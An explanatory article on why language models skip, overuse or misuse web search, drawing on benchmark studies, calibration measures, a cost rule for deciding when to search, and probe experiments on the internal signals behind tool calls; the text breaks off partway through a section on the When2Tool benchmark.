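# Why language models underuse retrieval they have access to, and how to fix it

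## What it means for a model to underuse retrieval

A language model underuses retrieval when retrieved text would have improved its answer, but it doesn't search, searches too little, or searches and then ignores the results. The model can draw an answer from two sources. One is its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and what it can state from these alone is called its parametric knowledge, or memory. The other is retrieved evidence, which is text that software fetches from a search engine or document store and adds to the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers.

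A clear example of underuse followed the US capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Hours later, *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT's response included "That didn't happen" and a denial that the United States had invaded. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave ChatGPT the same prompt. This time it searched the web and answered correctly.

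*Wired* had blamed the error on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds nothing, which for this version of ChatGPT was September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). The cutoff alone cannot explain the two replies, because it would have produced the same stale answer both times, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The center concluded that the system decides inconsistently when to search. It inferred this from two replies, however, and the web held more coverage by the second one. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether ChatGPT skipped the search the first time or searched and missed the news.

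Most errors of this kind are more mundane, such as a chatbot naming the person who used to hold an office. In mid-2025 an assistant told DW, Germany's international broadcaster, that Olaf Scholz was chancellor, a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him. The answer was one of more than 3,000 that journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems. That figure includes both outdated and invented facts, so it doesn't measure how often assistants underuse retrieval.

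### Pipelines and agents

The standard way to give a model outside text is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its simplest form, software turns the user's question into a query, fetches the best-matching passages and gives them to the model with the question, so the model doesn't decide whether to retrieve or what to look for. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort such systems by who controls the order of steps. A pipeline follows a sequence its designer set in advance, even if that sequence repeats a step. In a search agent, the model decides as it works whether to look anything up, what to look for and how many times.

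In a search agent, the model only writes text. Ordinary software builds the prompt, runs the tools, feeds the results back and keeps the loop going. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness.

A pipeline that always retrieves cannot skip a search, but its model can still ignore the results. An agent can fail in both ways. Many products fall between the two, with a routing step that determines whether to retrieve before the model has seen any evidence. According to CJR, the big chatbot platforms work like this because live search uses computing power and adds delay, and they do not disclose how the routing works. Routing can cause a failure before the model writes anything. Perplexity, a search-based assistant, also denied Maduro's capture, and a company spokesman told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely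 fraud" and so used less computation on it.

A router also gets no feedback on its decisions. Tang and colleagues point out that when a router wrongly skips retrieval, the system still returns an answer, only a weaker one, with no trace of where the loss occurred. Finding out would require running the same query with retrieval.

### How a model makes a tool call

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

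$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The harness then picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and the process repeats.

A tool call is a piece of the model's output in a format that the harness recognises. The context lists the available tools, and the model has learned in training how to write a call. In Qwen3 and similar models, whose format *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reproduces, a call starts with a special marker, followed by a short structured record that gives the tool's name and then, for a search, the query. A parser, a small program with fixed rules, checks the output. *ASA* (2026) defines a call as having happened if and only if the parser reads the output as a valid call. The harness then runs the search, adds the results to the context and lets the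 model continue.

The model searches only if the opening marker of a call is selected as the next token. If, after the question about Maduro, the only two likely tokens are the word "That", with a logit of 4, and the call marker, with a logit of 3, softmax gives "That" a probability of 73% and the marker 27%. A harness that always takes the likeliest token will never search on this question, while one that samples from these probabilities will search about one time in four, with the same weights and the same prompt. Sampling could therefore lead a single model to deny an event on Saturday and look it up on Monday, though nothing shows that this is what happened to ChatGPT in January 2026.

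Small changes to a model's internal activations can make it more or less likely to call a tool. *ASA* took a vector associated with the intent to use a tool and added it to the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. At the stronger of two settings, this raised the logit for a tool call by 0.84 on average and its probability by about 5.5 percentage points. Subtracting the vector lowered the probability by about as much, and a random vector barely changed it.

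The preference for calling a tool also forms late in the model's computation. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examined each layer's activations when requests asked the model either to carry something out or merely to analyse it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could tell the two kinds of request apart from layer 1. The preference for the call token did not clearly separate them until layer 27, and the largest direct contributions to it came in layers 33 to 35. These requests differed in what the user wanted done, which is different from whether the model lacked a fact. Still, the experiment shows that information about the request can be present long before the output leans toward a call. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) likewise measures need and action separately, training one probe for whether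 the model needs a tool and another for whether it will call one.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the retrieval marker may come hundreds of tokens in, and the model could produce it or not at many points along the way.

### From question to answer

A search agent must judge whether it needs outside evidence, call the search tool, write the query, read the results, weigh them against its memory, and decide when to stop. It can underuse retrieval at any of these six steps.

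The need for retrieval is hard to judge in the Maduro case because the model's training data ends in 2024 with Maduro in office, and his capture in 2026 leaves no gap in that data. The model has to infer from the question itself that the answer may have changed. Even then, it may not make the call, because the marker that starts one can still be less probable than the first word of a direct reply.

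If the model does search, it has to write a query, and outdated information from its memory can shape that query. A search for "Maduro president 2024" would mostly return pages written before the raid. An outside observer often can't tell whether stale results come from the query or the search engine. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Microsoft's Copilot what NATO does, Copilot accurately cited a 2023 CBC story and reported 30 members. NATO had 32 members when CBC asked, as the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) notes.

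The same project asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, a month after the death of Francis and with Leo XIV already in office. Three assistants named Francis, and their answers, which EBU and BBC reproduce in the full report, seem to go wrong at different points:

- Gemini cited nothing and advised the user to look for articles on the broadcaster's own website. That is what a skipped search would look like, though the reply alone cannot prove it.
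- ChatGPT cited a page from the Finnish broadcaster Yle and, irrelevantly, Wikipedia's article about Yle. The EBU toolkit records that the correct name was available in the cited source, presumably the Yle page. If so, the search had succeeded and the reading failed.
- Copilot called Francis the current pope and then gave the date of his death, with the same Wikipedia article as the source for both statements. The decisive fact had reached the answer and had not changed it.

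Copilot's reply failed at the weighing step, where a model decides how much to trust retrieved text over its existing knowledge. In the Maduro case, a model would make the same mistake if it retrieved news of the raid and dismissed it. Perplexity's output had a similarly dismissive tone, suggesting that "sensational claims" of a capture probably came from misinformation.

The last way a model can underuse retrieval is by stopping its search too early. It might run one search on Maduro, find an article from December 2025 and answer from that. Stopping early does the most harm on multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more separate facts. To answer "Who took over from the president whom US forces captured in January 2026?", for example, the model must establish who was captured and then who succeeded him, and at each step it could give a plausible but wrong answer from memory.

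These replies came from the free versions of mid-2025 and are weak evidence of how often current models fail. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of GPT‑5.5 Instant lists "deciding when to use web search" among the model's improvements, so OpenAI at least treats this decision as a skill to train.

### Too little search and too much

Under-search means answering without a search, or before enough searches, when the question needed more evidence. Over-search means searching when it cannot improve the answer. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what the model would have done otherwise. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs each task in three modes: no tool, the model's own decision, and a compulsory tool call. The no-tool mode is a closed-book test, in which the model answers with search and browsing removed. Comparing it with the compulsory mode gives a verdict on the model's own choice:

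| Closed-book answer | Answer with compulsory search | If the model searched | If the model did not search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Good decision | Under-search |
| Right | Right | Over-search, at a cost in time and money | Good decision |
| Right | Wrong | Over-search that can spoil the answer | Good decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | The search did not help | Unclear: a better query might have helped |

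The table's verdicts are less precise than they look. A correct answer given without retrieval may be a lucky guess, and a search that doesn't change the answer still helps a user who wants a source to check.

Closed-book results also do not predict what a model does when its search returns nothing. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 claims to be checked against electronic component datasheets. With no document tool, the model gave a value for 17 claims and got 7 right. When it had the full set of tools but every call returned nothing, it gave only one value, which was wrong. The harness forced the model to use its tools, so the second result shows how it behaves after a failed lookup but doesn't show whether it would have chosen to search.

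The two errors trade off against each other. One baseline in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) steered the model toward the tool only when the probability that its first token would open a call exceeded a cutoff. With a low cutoff, the model made 0.94 calls per task and got 86.7% of tasks right. Raising the cutoff until calls fell to 0.76 per task lowered accuracy by only about one point, so most of the calls it removed had been unnecessary. Raising it until calls fell to 0.32 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, because it also removed calls that the tasks needed.

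### Calibration

To search only when its memory is unreliable, a model needs a signal of when that is. The usual candidate is its confidence, which a tester can measure from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, from a number the model gives on request, or from how often repeated answers agree. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, about 80% of its answers are right.

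The common measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Take an invented model that answers 100 questions closed-book:

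| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 35 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The ECE is 0.020 + 0.030 + 0.125 = 0.175. If the model skips the search for everything in the high bin, it answers 50 questions from memory and gets 15 wrong, instead of the two or three expected from its stated confidence. Its overconfidence leads it to search too little. In the low bin, the model is right more often than its confidence suggests, so it will look up some things it already knew.

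ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it takes the absolute value of each gap. It can also be zero when confidence is useless for deciding what to look up. The invented model got 63 of its 100 answers right. If it had reported a confidence of 0.63 every time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help pick out the 37 questions worth looking up. A search rule needs confidence to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and ECE doesn't measure that.

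## When a search is worth making, and how often models get it wrong

How unsure a model should be before it searches depends on how much the search would help and what it would cost. Let $p_m$ be the probability that the model answers correctly from memory, $p_s$ the probability that it answers correctly after searching, and $c$ the cost of a search in units of one correct answer. If $c$ is 0.05, twenty searches cost as much as one correct answer is worth. Answering from memory is then worth $p_m$ on average, and searching first is worth $p_s - c$, so the model should search when

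$$p_s - p_m > c$$

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for tools in general. A tool call is worth making when it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than the extra resources it uses, weighted by how much the system's designer cares about saving them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, according to *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025). At that price, $c$ is 0.05 when a correct answer is worth 20 cents. The real cost is somewhat higher, because the user waits longer and the model has to read the results.

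Suppose $p_m$ is 0.55, $p_s$ is 0.85 and $c$ is 0.05. The gain from searching is 0.30, six times $c$. Over 100 such questions, searching gives 85 correct answers, or a net value of 80 after subtracting $c$ for each search. Answering from memory gives 55.

If the model is overconfident and puts its own $p_m$ at 0.85, the search seems to add nothing, so the model skips it. Per 100 questions, it loses 30 correct answers and avoids searching equivalent in value to five, a net loss of 25. At an estimate of 0.75, the model would still search because the apparent gain of 0.10 exceeds $c$, so its overconfidence would do no harm. The decision changes only when the estimate passes 0.80, which is $p_s - c$.

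The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the model's memory really is right 85% of the time and it searches anyway, it loses only the 0.05, so one skipped search of the first kind loses as much as five wasted ones. This ratio assumes that searching doesn't make the answer worse. If irrelevant results lead the model to abandon a correct answer, $p_s$ is below $p_m$ and the model loses accuracy as well as the 0.05.

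The rule so far treats a wrong answer as worth nothing. If a wrong answer does as much harm as $w$ correct answers do good, the condition becomes $(1+w)(p_s - p_m) > c$. With $w = 4$, a search is worth making if it raises accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The rule also applies to each further search, with $p_m$ replaced by the chance of answering correctly from the evidence gathered so far.

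A model can therefore sometimes decide whether to search without knowing anything about the search engine. Since $p_s$ cannot exceed 1, the gain cannot exceed $1 - p_m$. *To Call or Not to Call* also points out this bound. If a search must raise the probability of a correct answer by at least 0.05 to be worthwhile, a model that is right more than 95% of the time from memory should not search, however good the engine is. A low $p_m$ is much less decisive, because the search may fail too. Predicting $p_s$ requires predicting what the engine will return and how the model will use it.

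### Measuring need for one model at a time

The simplest way to test search decisions is to label each question in advance as needing a search or not. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) does this with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half are about common knowledge, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. The other half are about details from news stories of 17 and 18 November 2025, such as which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi.

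The common-knowledge label is reliable, since all five commercial models in the study answered at least 98.5% of those questions correctly without search. The news label is less reliable. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 37% of the news questions correctly without a search tool, partly because the options and wording give some answers away.

Labels can also mark a search as unnecessary when it would help. Kale collected 783 questions about facts from before the models' cutoffs, which a model should in principle be able to answer from memory. GPT-5 answered 75.5% of them correctly closed-book and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 41.4%, so for Haiku, a search on one of these questions was more often useful than wasteful.

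The alternative is to measure need separately for each model. Zeng and colleagues had each model attempt every question 1,024 times without tools and took the share of correct answers as its $p_m$. Most studies run each question once, so a question with a true $p_m$ of 0.55 would look "known" a little more than half the time. Eight runs still leave a standard error of about 0.18, while 1,024 runs bring it below 0.02.

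How often a model needs to search, measured this way, differs a lot between models. *To Call or Not to Call* gave seven models the same 500 requests to describe a person, place, product or other entity. Requiring a search produced a better answer than providing no tool on 61% of requests for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and on 39% for the newer GPT-5.5, so no single set of labels for which requests need a search could be right for both.

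### When the answer has changed since training

The clearest case for searching is a question whose answer changed after the model's cutoff, because $p_m$ is then close to zero. Kale took the questions about offices, company leadership and other changing facts from the set of 783, rewrote them in the present tense, and kept the 288 whose answers had changed since the models' training. The current results come from tests run between 15 and 20 August 2026. The prompt asked for a short answer and did not mention searching. Each model could search at most twice, and an answer counted as right only if it matched an accepted wording.

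The models searched on most of these questions. When they did not, they got none right.

| Model | Share of the 288 searched | Skipped searches | Wrong after searching | Accuracy with built-in search | Accuracy with external pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 36 | about 55 | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 26 | about 87 | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 23 | about 59 | 71.4% | 90.9% |
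| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 18 | 79 to 92 | 66.2% | 88.1% |

The counts of skipped and failed searches follow from Kale's published rates. Sonnet's figure is a range because its overall accuracy and its accuracy by number of searches are slightly inconsistent.

GPT-5 gave about 82 wrong answers. It skipped the search on 23 of them and searched unsuccessfully on the other 59 or so. Skipped searches account for a little over a quarter of its errors, and for between about a sixth and two fifths of the other models' errors. Grading by exact match probably marks a few correct answers as wrong, which would inflate the number of failed searches, but hardly enough for skipped searches to outnumber them.

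The external pipeline in the last column searched Google for every question, had the same model summarise the titles and snippets of the top two results, and then had it answer from the summary. It beat built-in search by 19 to 25 percentage points. Searching every time explains only part of that lead. If GPT-5 had searched on all 23 questions it skipped and got every one right, its accuracy would have risen by eight points, but the pipeline led it by 19.5. The rest must come from the queries, the search engine, the selection of sources or the reading. Kale presents the result as a comparison of whole systems, so it doesn't show which of these mattered most.

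Two annotators traced 75 wrong answers per model, drawn from the 288 questions, to the earliest step that went wrong. For GPT-5 mini and the two Claude models, that step was a poor query or a poor source in 84% to 89% of cases. In the rest, the model found adequate evidence but misused it. In one of Kale's examples, from the older set of questions, the model had to name who ran the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO", leaving out the year, and returned a later chief executive.

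Accuracy also falls as the number of searches rises. On the changed questions, GPT-5 got 81% right after one search and 69% after two. On the 783 older questions, GPT-5 mini got 94% right when it did not search, 86% after one search and 65% after two. Kale interprets the pattern on the older questions as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can harm accuracy.

These figures don't support that reading, because the model chose which questions to search. GPT-5 mini answered 52% of all the questions correctly without search, so the ones it didn't search were mostly ones it knew, and the ones it searched twice were the hardest. A fair comparison uses the same questions with and without search. On all 783, turning search on raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 52% to 85% and GPT-5's from 76% to 91%.

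Search did make the models' stated confidence less reliable. On the 783 questions, expected calibration error rose for every model when search was on:

| Model | ECE closed-book | ECE with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Kale attributes the rise to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation if the figures cover all 783 questions. GPT-5 got 90.7% of them right, so even a stated confidence of 100% on every answer would have produced an ECE of only 0.09. It must have been underconfident on some answers. Either way, a model's stated confidence after a first search is a poor guide to whether it should search again.

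Kale's questions often contained a hint such as "currently" or "as of now". Without such a hint, models search less. Pathirage and Srijomkwan split their news questions by whether the wording included a year, "recent", "latest" or something similar:

| Model | Searched, with a time cue | Searched, without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% |

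GPT-5 mini and xAI's Grok 4 Fast were selective, searching on only 1% of the common-knowledge questions. But part of that selectivity is sensitivity to wording, since only one of those 200 questions had a time cue. A question like "Who is the president of Venezuela?" has no time cue, yet outdated memory is most harmful on questions of this kind.

Mistral Small is the clearest case of under-search in these tests. It searched on 39 of 191 news questions and got 38 of those right. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although it had a search tool. The system prompt may have contributed, since it included an instruction to search only for current information or obscure facts the model did not know. But Grok 4 Fast received the same instruction and searched on 90% of the news questions. A fault in the test code kept GPT-5 mini from receiving it. Similar faults make the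 study's results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku unusable.

### When memory may be enough

Most questions people ask a chatbot are less clear-cut, and a search may improve the answer, make no difference or make it worse. *To Call or Not to Call* uses 500 requests from real ChatGPT conversations, each asking for a paragraph about an entity. It scores each answer by the share of its claims that another model, with web access, judged correct.

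| Model | Closed-book | Model's own decision | Compulsory search | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.70 (searched 0%) | 0.83 | 0.88 (searched 51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.72 (searched 30%) | 0.76 | 0.81 (searched 61%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 (searched 92%) | 0.80 | 0.85 (searched 59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 (searched 32%) | 0.86 | 0.94 (searched 39%) |

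Mistral never searched and scored 13 points lower than it would have by always searching. GPT-OSS searched on half as many requests as would have benefited and scored four points lower. Google's Gemma searched on almost every request and scored no worse on average than it would have by always searching, but a more selective policy would have scored higher with a third fewer searches.

GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of requests, close to the ideal 39%, but gained nothing, so it was often searching on the wrong ones. Its search rate alone would have made its decisions look good. The hindsight column somewhat overstates what any model could achieve, because it takes the better of two answers to each request, and some of the difference between them is luck. GPT-5.5 ran with random sampling, so two answers to the same request would differ even without a search.

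A compulsory search could make answers much worse. GPT-OSS scored at least 0.9 closed-book on 150 requests, and searching moved 48 of those answers into a lower scoring band. Asked about "Sky Blue", it described the colour from memory, and every claim was correct. The search returned pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. The new answer was about football, and the score fell to 0.58.

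The wording of the task probably influenced the search rates too. The Mistral model never searched for the entities, but it searched on 80% of 314 short factual questions, such as which NFL team is based in Dallas. GPT-5.5 tended to over-search on these questions. It searched on 49% of them, though searching helped on only 11%, and requiring it to search lowered its accuracy from 65% to 57%. The harness returned only titles, snippets and links from up to five results, so a tool that opened whole pages might have done better.

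The study also asked each model whether it needed help, without mentioning search. It treats the reply as the model's perceived need and the decision to search as its perceived utility, which is whether it expects searching to improve the answer. Neither perceived need nor perceived utility matched its true value well. The replies changed with the wording of the question, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after saying it needed no help.

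Adding a price to the prompt did not fix the decisions. *To Call or Not to Call* told the models what each search cost and how many more searches their $10,000 budget would cover. Most cut back as the price rose, but they regularly overspent. When they had to work out the remaining number of searches themselves, none kept its use under control. They were also poor at saving searches for the requests that would gain most, as the rule requires when searches are limited.

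Differences between models are just as large on ordinary chatbot prompts. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models through their makers' interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. For each model, they then switched search off, reran the prompts it had searched on, and had a judge model score the factual accuracy of both answers out of five.

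| Model | Prompts searched | Accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 |

Search helped three of the models. It made Claude's answers more complete but slightly lowered their factual score, so by that measure many of the 825 searches were not worth making for Claude. The judge was fairly crude, though, and its scores came within one point of human scores only 67% to 77% of the time.

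Amani and colleagues didn't rerun the unsearched prompts with a compulsory search, so their experiment can't detect cases where a model should have searched but didn't. They therefore go too far in concluding that models are good at recognising when they don't need a search. They base this on each model scoring higher on the prompts it left unsearched than on the ones it searched. GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.97 on the 860 prompts it left unsearched, which leaves room for improvement.

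A model's instructions account for some of these differences, but the model itself accounts for more. The same study gave OpenAI models one another's published system prompts. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts with its own instructions and on 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and on only 169 with o4-mini's.

The strongest evidence of over-use comes from Zeng and colleagues, who gave models a Python interpreter for maths problems. This is not direct evidence about search engines, but the models faced the same decision about whether to use a tool. Zeng and colleagues sorted school-level word problems into easy and hard according to how often each model solved them without the interpreter. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, called it 0.53 times per easy problem and 0.58 times per hard one, so they used it almost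 as often on problems they could solve alone as on problems they mostly could not.

Access to the tool lowered these models' accuracy from 93% to 86% on the easy problems and raised it from 16% to 46% on the hard ones. Some of both changes is probably an artefact. The same eight attempts seem to have been used to sort the problems and to set the baseline, and a model would do worse on a rerun of problems it had solved by luck. The larger test avoids this by using 1,024 attempts per problem. In that test, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, still did worse with the tool on problems that it solved more than about 80% of the time alone.

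Qwen3-8B also made both errors on that test. It averaged 2.2 calls on problems it almost always solved unaided, but often made no call on problems it solved less than a fifth of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had the same failure on hard problems. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model wrongly treats such problems as already solved.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, increased the number of calls. When the reward depended only on a correct final answer, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per competition problem, because a reward that doesn't penalize calls sets $c$ to zero in the search rule, and any call that raises the chance of success at all is then worth making. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted a small amount from the reward for each call in a correct solution. The average across three sets of problems fell from 5.1 calls to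 1.7, and accuracy dropped by about one point.

### The models of late 2026

Kale's test included no model released after February 2026. The newest evidence comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which gave five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 26 engineering tasks that take hours, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Each model attempted each task eight times with web search and eight times without. The prompt invited the models to search whenever it would help.

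Few attempts used the tool, and having it made no measurable difference to the average score. This could mean the models were searching too little, so the researchers told Opus and Sol, on five of the tasks, to research earlier work before writing any code. Nearly all of these attempts searched, but the scores still did not measurably change.

The models already knew most of what they found by searching. A review of 363 attempts that used the web traced 180 retrieved ideas into the finished work, and 132 of these also appeared in the same model's attempts without search. Searching did help with small, exact facts. In one attempt, Opus had already planned its approach to a GPU program when it looked up the exact syntax of an instruction, and it had a faster working version nine minutes later.

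These tasks are an unusually poor test for under-search because the designers accepted a task only if adapting published work left a lot of engineering to do, which limits how much any search can help. The result also doesn't cover questions about recent events, whose answers the models cannot already know.

On hard academic questions the gains were small too. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested five leading models with their makers' own web search and no limit on its use, and search added 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, searching on every question would have lowered the net score for most of that range, and an agent usually makes more than one search per question. Selective searching could still help, since an average gain of two points may come from a large gain on a few questions and none on the others.

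### Which error dominates

For strong commercial models on questions that are obviously about the present, failed searches are a larger problem than skipped ones. In Kale's test, failed searches outnumbered skipped ones by at least three to two for every model. Making GPT-5 search every time would have removed at most 23 of its 82 errors.

Searching too little becomes the main error when nothing in the question signals that the model's memory is out of date. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast skipped the search on about a fifth of such questions, and Mistral Small skipped it on nearly all of them. Some models also search too little regardless of topic, as Mistral Small did on the entity requests. When a fact has changed, skipping the search saves one cent but loses nearly the whole value of a correct answer.

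On stable facts and easy problems, models more often search too much than too little, especially after reinforcement learning with tools and no penalty for using them. An unnecessary search usually does little harm, but it does more when the results are about something else, as with "Sky Blue". Similar harm appears in other tests when a question has no answer to retrieve.

The same model can search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should, so its overall search rate is a poor measure of its judgment. GPT-5.5 searched at a nearly ideal rate on the entity requests but gained nothing from its searches.

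## Why a model that registers a gap may still not search

A model may answer from memory when it should have searched either because its activations held no sign that its memory was unreliable, or because they held one that didn't affect whether it searched. In the first case, the model has to learn something new about its own limits. In the second, a small program could read the sign from the activations and decide whether to search, without retraining the model.

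*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* separates a model's internal estimate of whether it needs a tool from the act of calling one, to look for cases where the model doesn't act on its estimate. The University of Maryland researchers asked each model every question ten times without tools and counted the question as needing a tool if any of the ten answers was wrong. They then asked it again with a tool available and recorded whether the model called it, always selecting the most likely token to avoid random variation.

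One of the study's two question sets was TruthfulQA, 817 factual questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions. The tool for these questions was a search engine. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Questions needing a search | Searched | Not searched | Share of needed searches skipped | Share of other questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
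| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 69 | 146 | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 103 | 153 | 60% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 98 | 130 | 57% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 58 | 164 | 74% | 17% |

These small open models skipped between 57% and 74% of the searches they needed. Every model searched more often when it needed to, but the link between needing a search and making one was weak. Qwen3-4B, for example, searched on 40% of the questions that needed a search and 34% of those that didn't.

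On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B overused its tool more often than it underused it. Across 4,000 problems, it skipped the calculator on only 140 of the 578 that needed it, and used it on 1,526 that it could reliably solve alone. A general reluctance to call tools therefore can't explain its skipped searches on TruthfulQA.

### Two probes and the angle between them

To find where the decisions went wrong, the researchers trained two probes on each model's activations, one to predict whether the model needed the tool and the other to predict whether it would call it. Each probe takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at one layer and one token, multiplies them by a set of learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$, and turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

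$$\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)$$

The researchers tested the probes on questions not used to train them and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The call probe scored 0.4 or higher at most layers and tokens in nearly every model. The need probe reached 0.4 across wide regions of layers and tokens on arithmetic, but only in small regions on TruthfulQA. This difference persisted in Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, where the need probe reached 0.4 at 86% of the tested positions on arithmetic and 40% on TruthfulQA.

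A probe's weights also define a direction: moving the activations that way raises the probe's output. The cosine of the angle between the two directions shows how closely they agree:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{need}}\cdot\mathbf{w}_{\text{call}}}{\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{need}}\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{call}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 between the need and call directions means that anything that raises the need signal also raises the call signal, while a cosine of 0 means that changing one leaves the other unchanged. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the directions were partly aligned on arithmetic. In the late layers, at the last token of the question, where the model determines the first token of its reply, the cosine was near 0. In the 70B model, the cosine at the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

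The researchers then took the need probe's output at that last position as the model's own estimate and traced each wrong decision in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most often the estimate was right and the action contradicted it. In many of these cases the probe's output was close to 0 or 1, so the question was not borderline.

Finally, software forced the model to open a call when the probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise. On held-out TruthfulQA questions, the share of decisions that did not match the model's need fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On arithmetic, it fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

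The TruthfulQA gains are smaller than they look. Qwen3-8B needed a search on 26% of those questions, so never searching would have produced a mismatch rate of only about 26%, lower than that of the model's own decisions. Compared with never searching, the probe lowered the mismatch rate by about six percentage points for Qwen3-8B and twelve for Llama-3.1-8B. The mismatch rate also counts wasted and skipped searches equally, although a skipped search usually does far more harm. The study did not report whether the forced searches led to better answers.

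### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reaches the same diagnosis with a broader test, When2Tool, which has 18 environments, each a set of tasks with simulated tools. Some tasks involve calculations that may be too large to do unaided, some need facts the model may not have, and some require tracing a procedure, such as a short program, that may be too long to follow reliably. Fifteen environments use single questions, and the other three use sequences of three dependent steps. Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. In the history environment, for example, an easy task is about the first Moon landing, a medium one is about the Treaty of Tordesillas, and a hard one is about the "Accord of Velmorath", an invented event whose date exists only in the tool's database.

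In tests, four Qwen3 models and two Llama models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, called tools too often when given no instruction on how freely to use them. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

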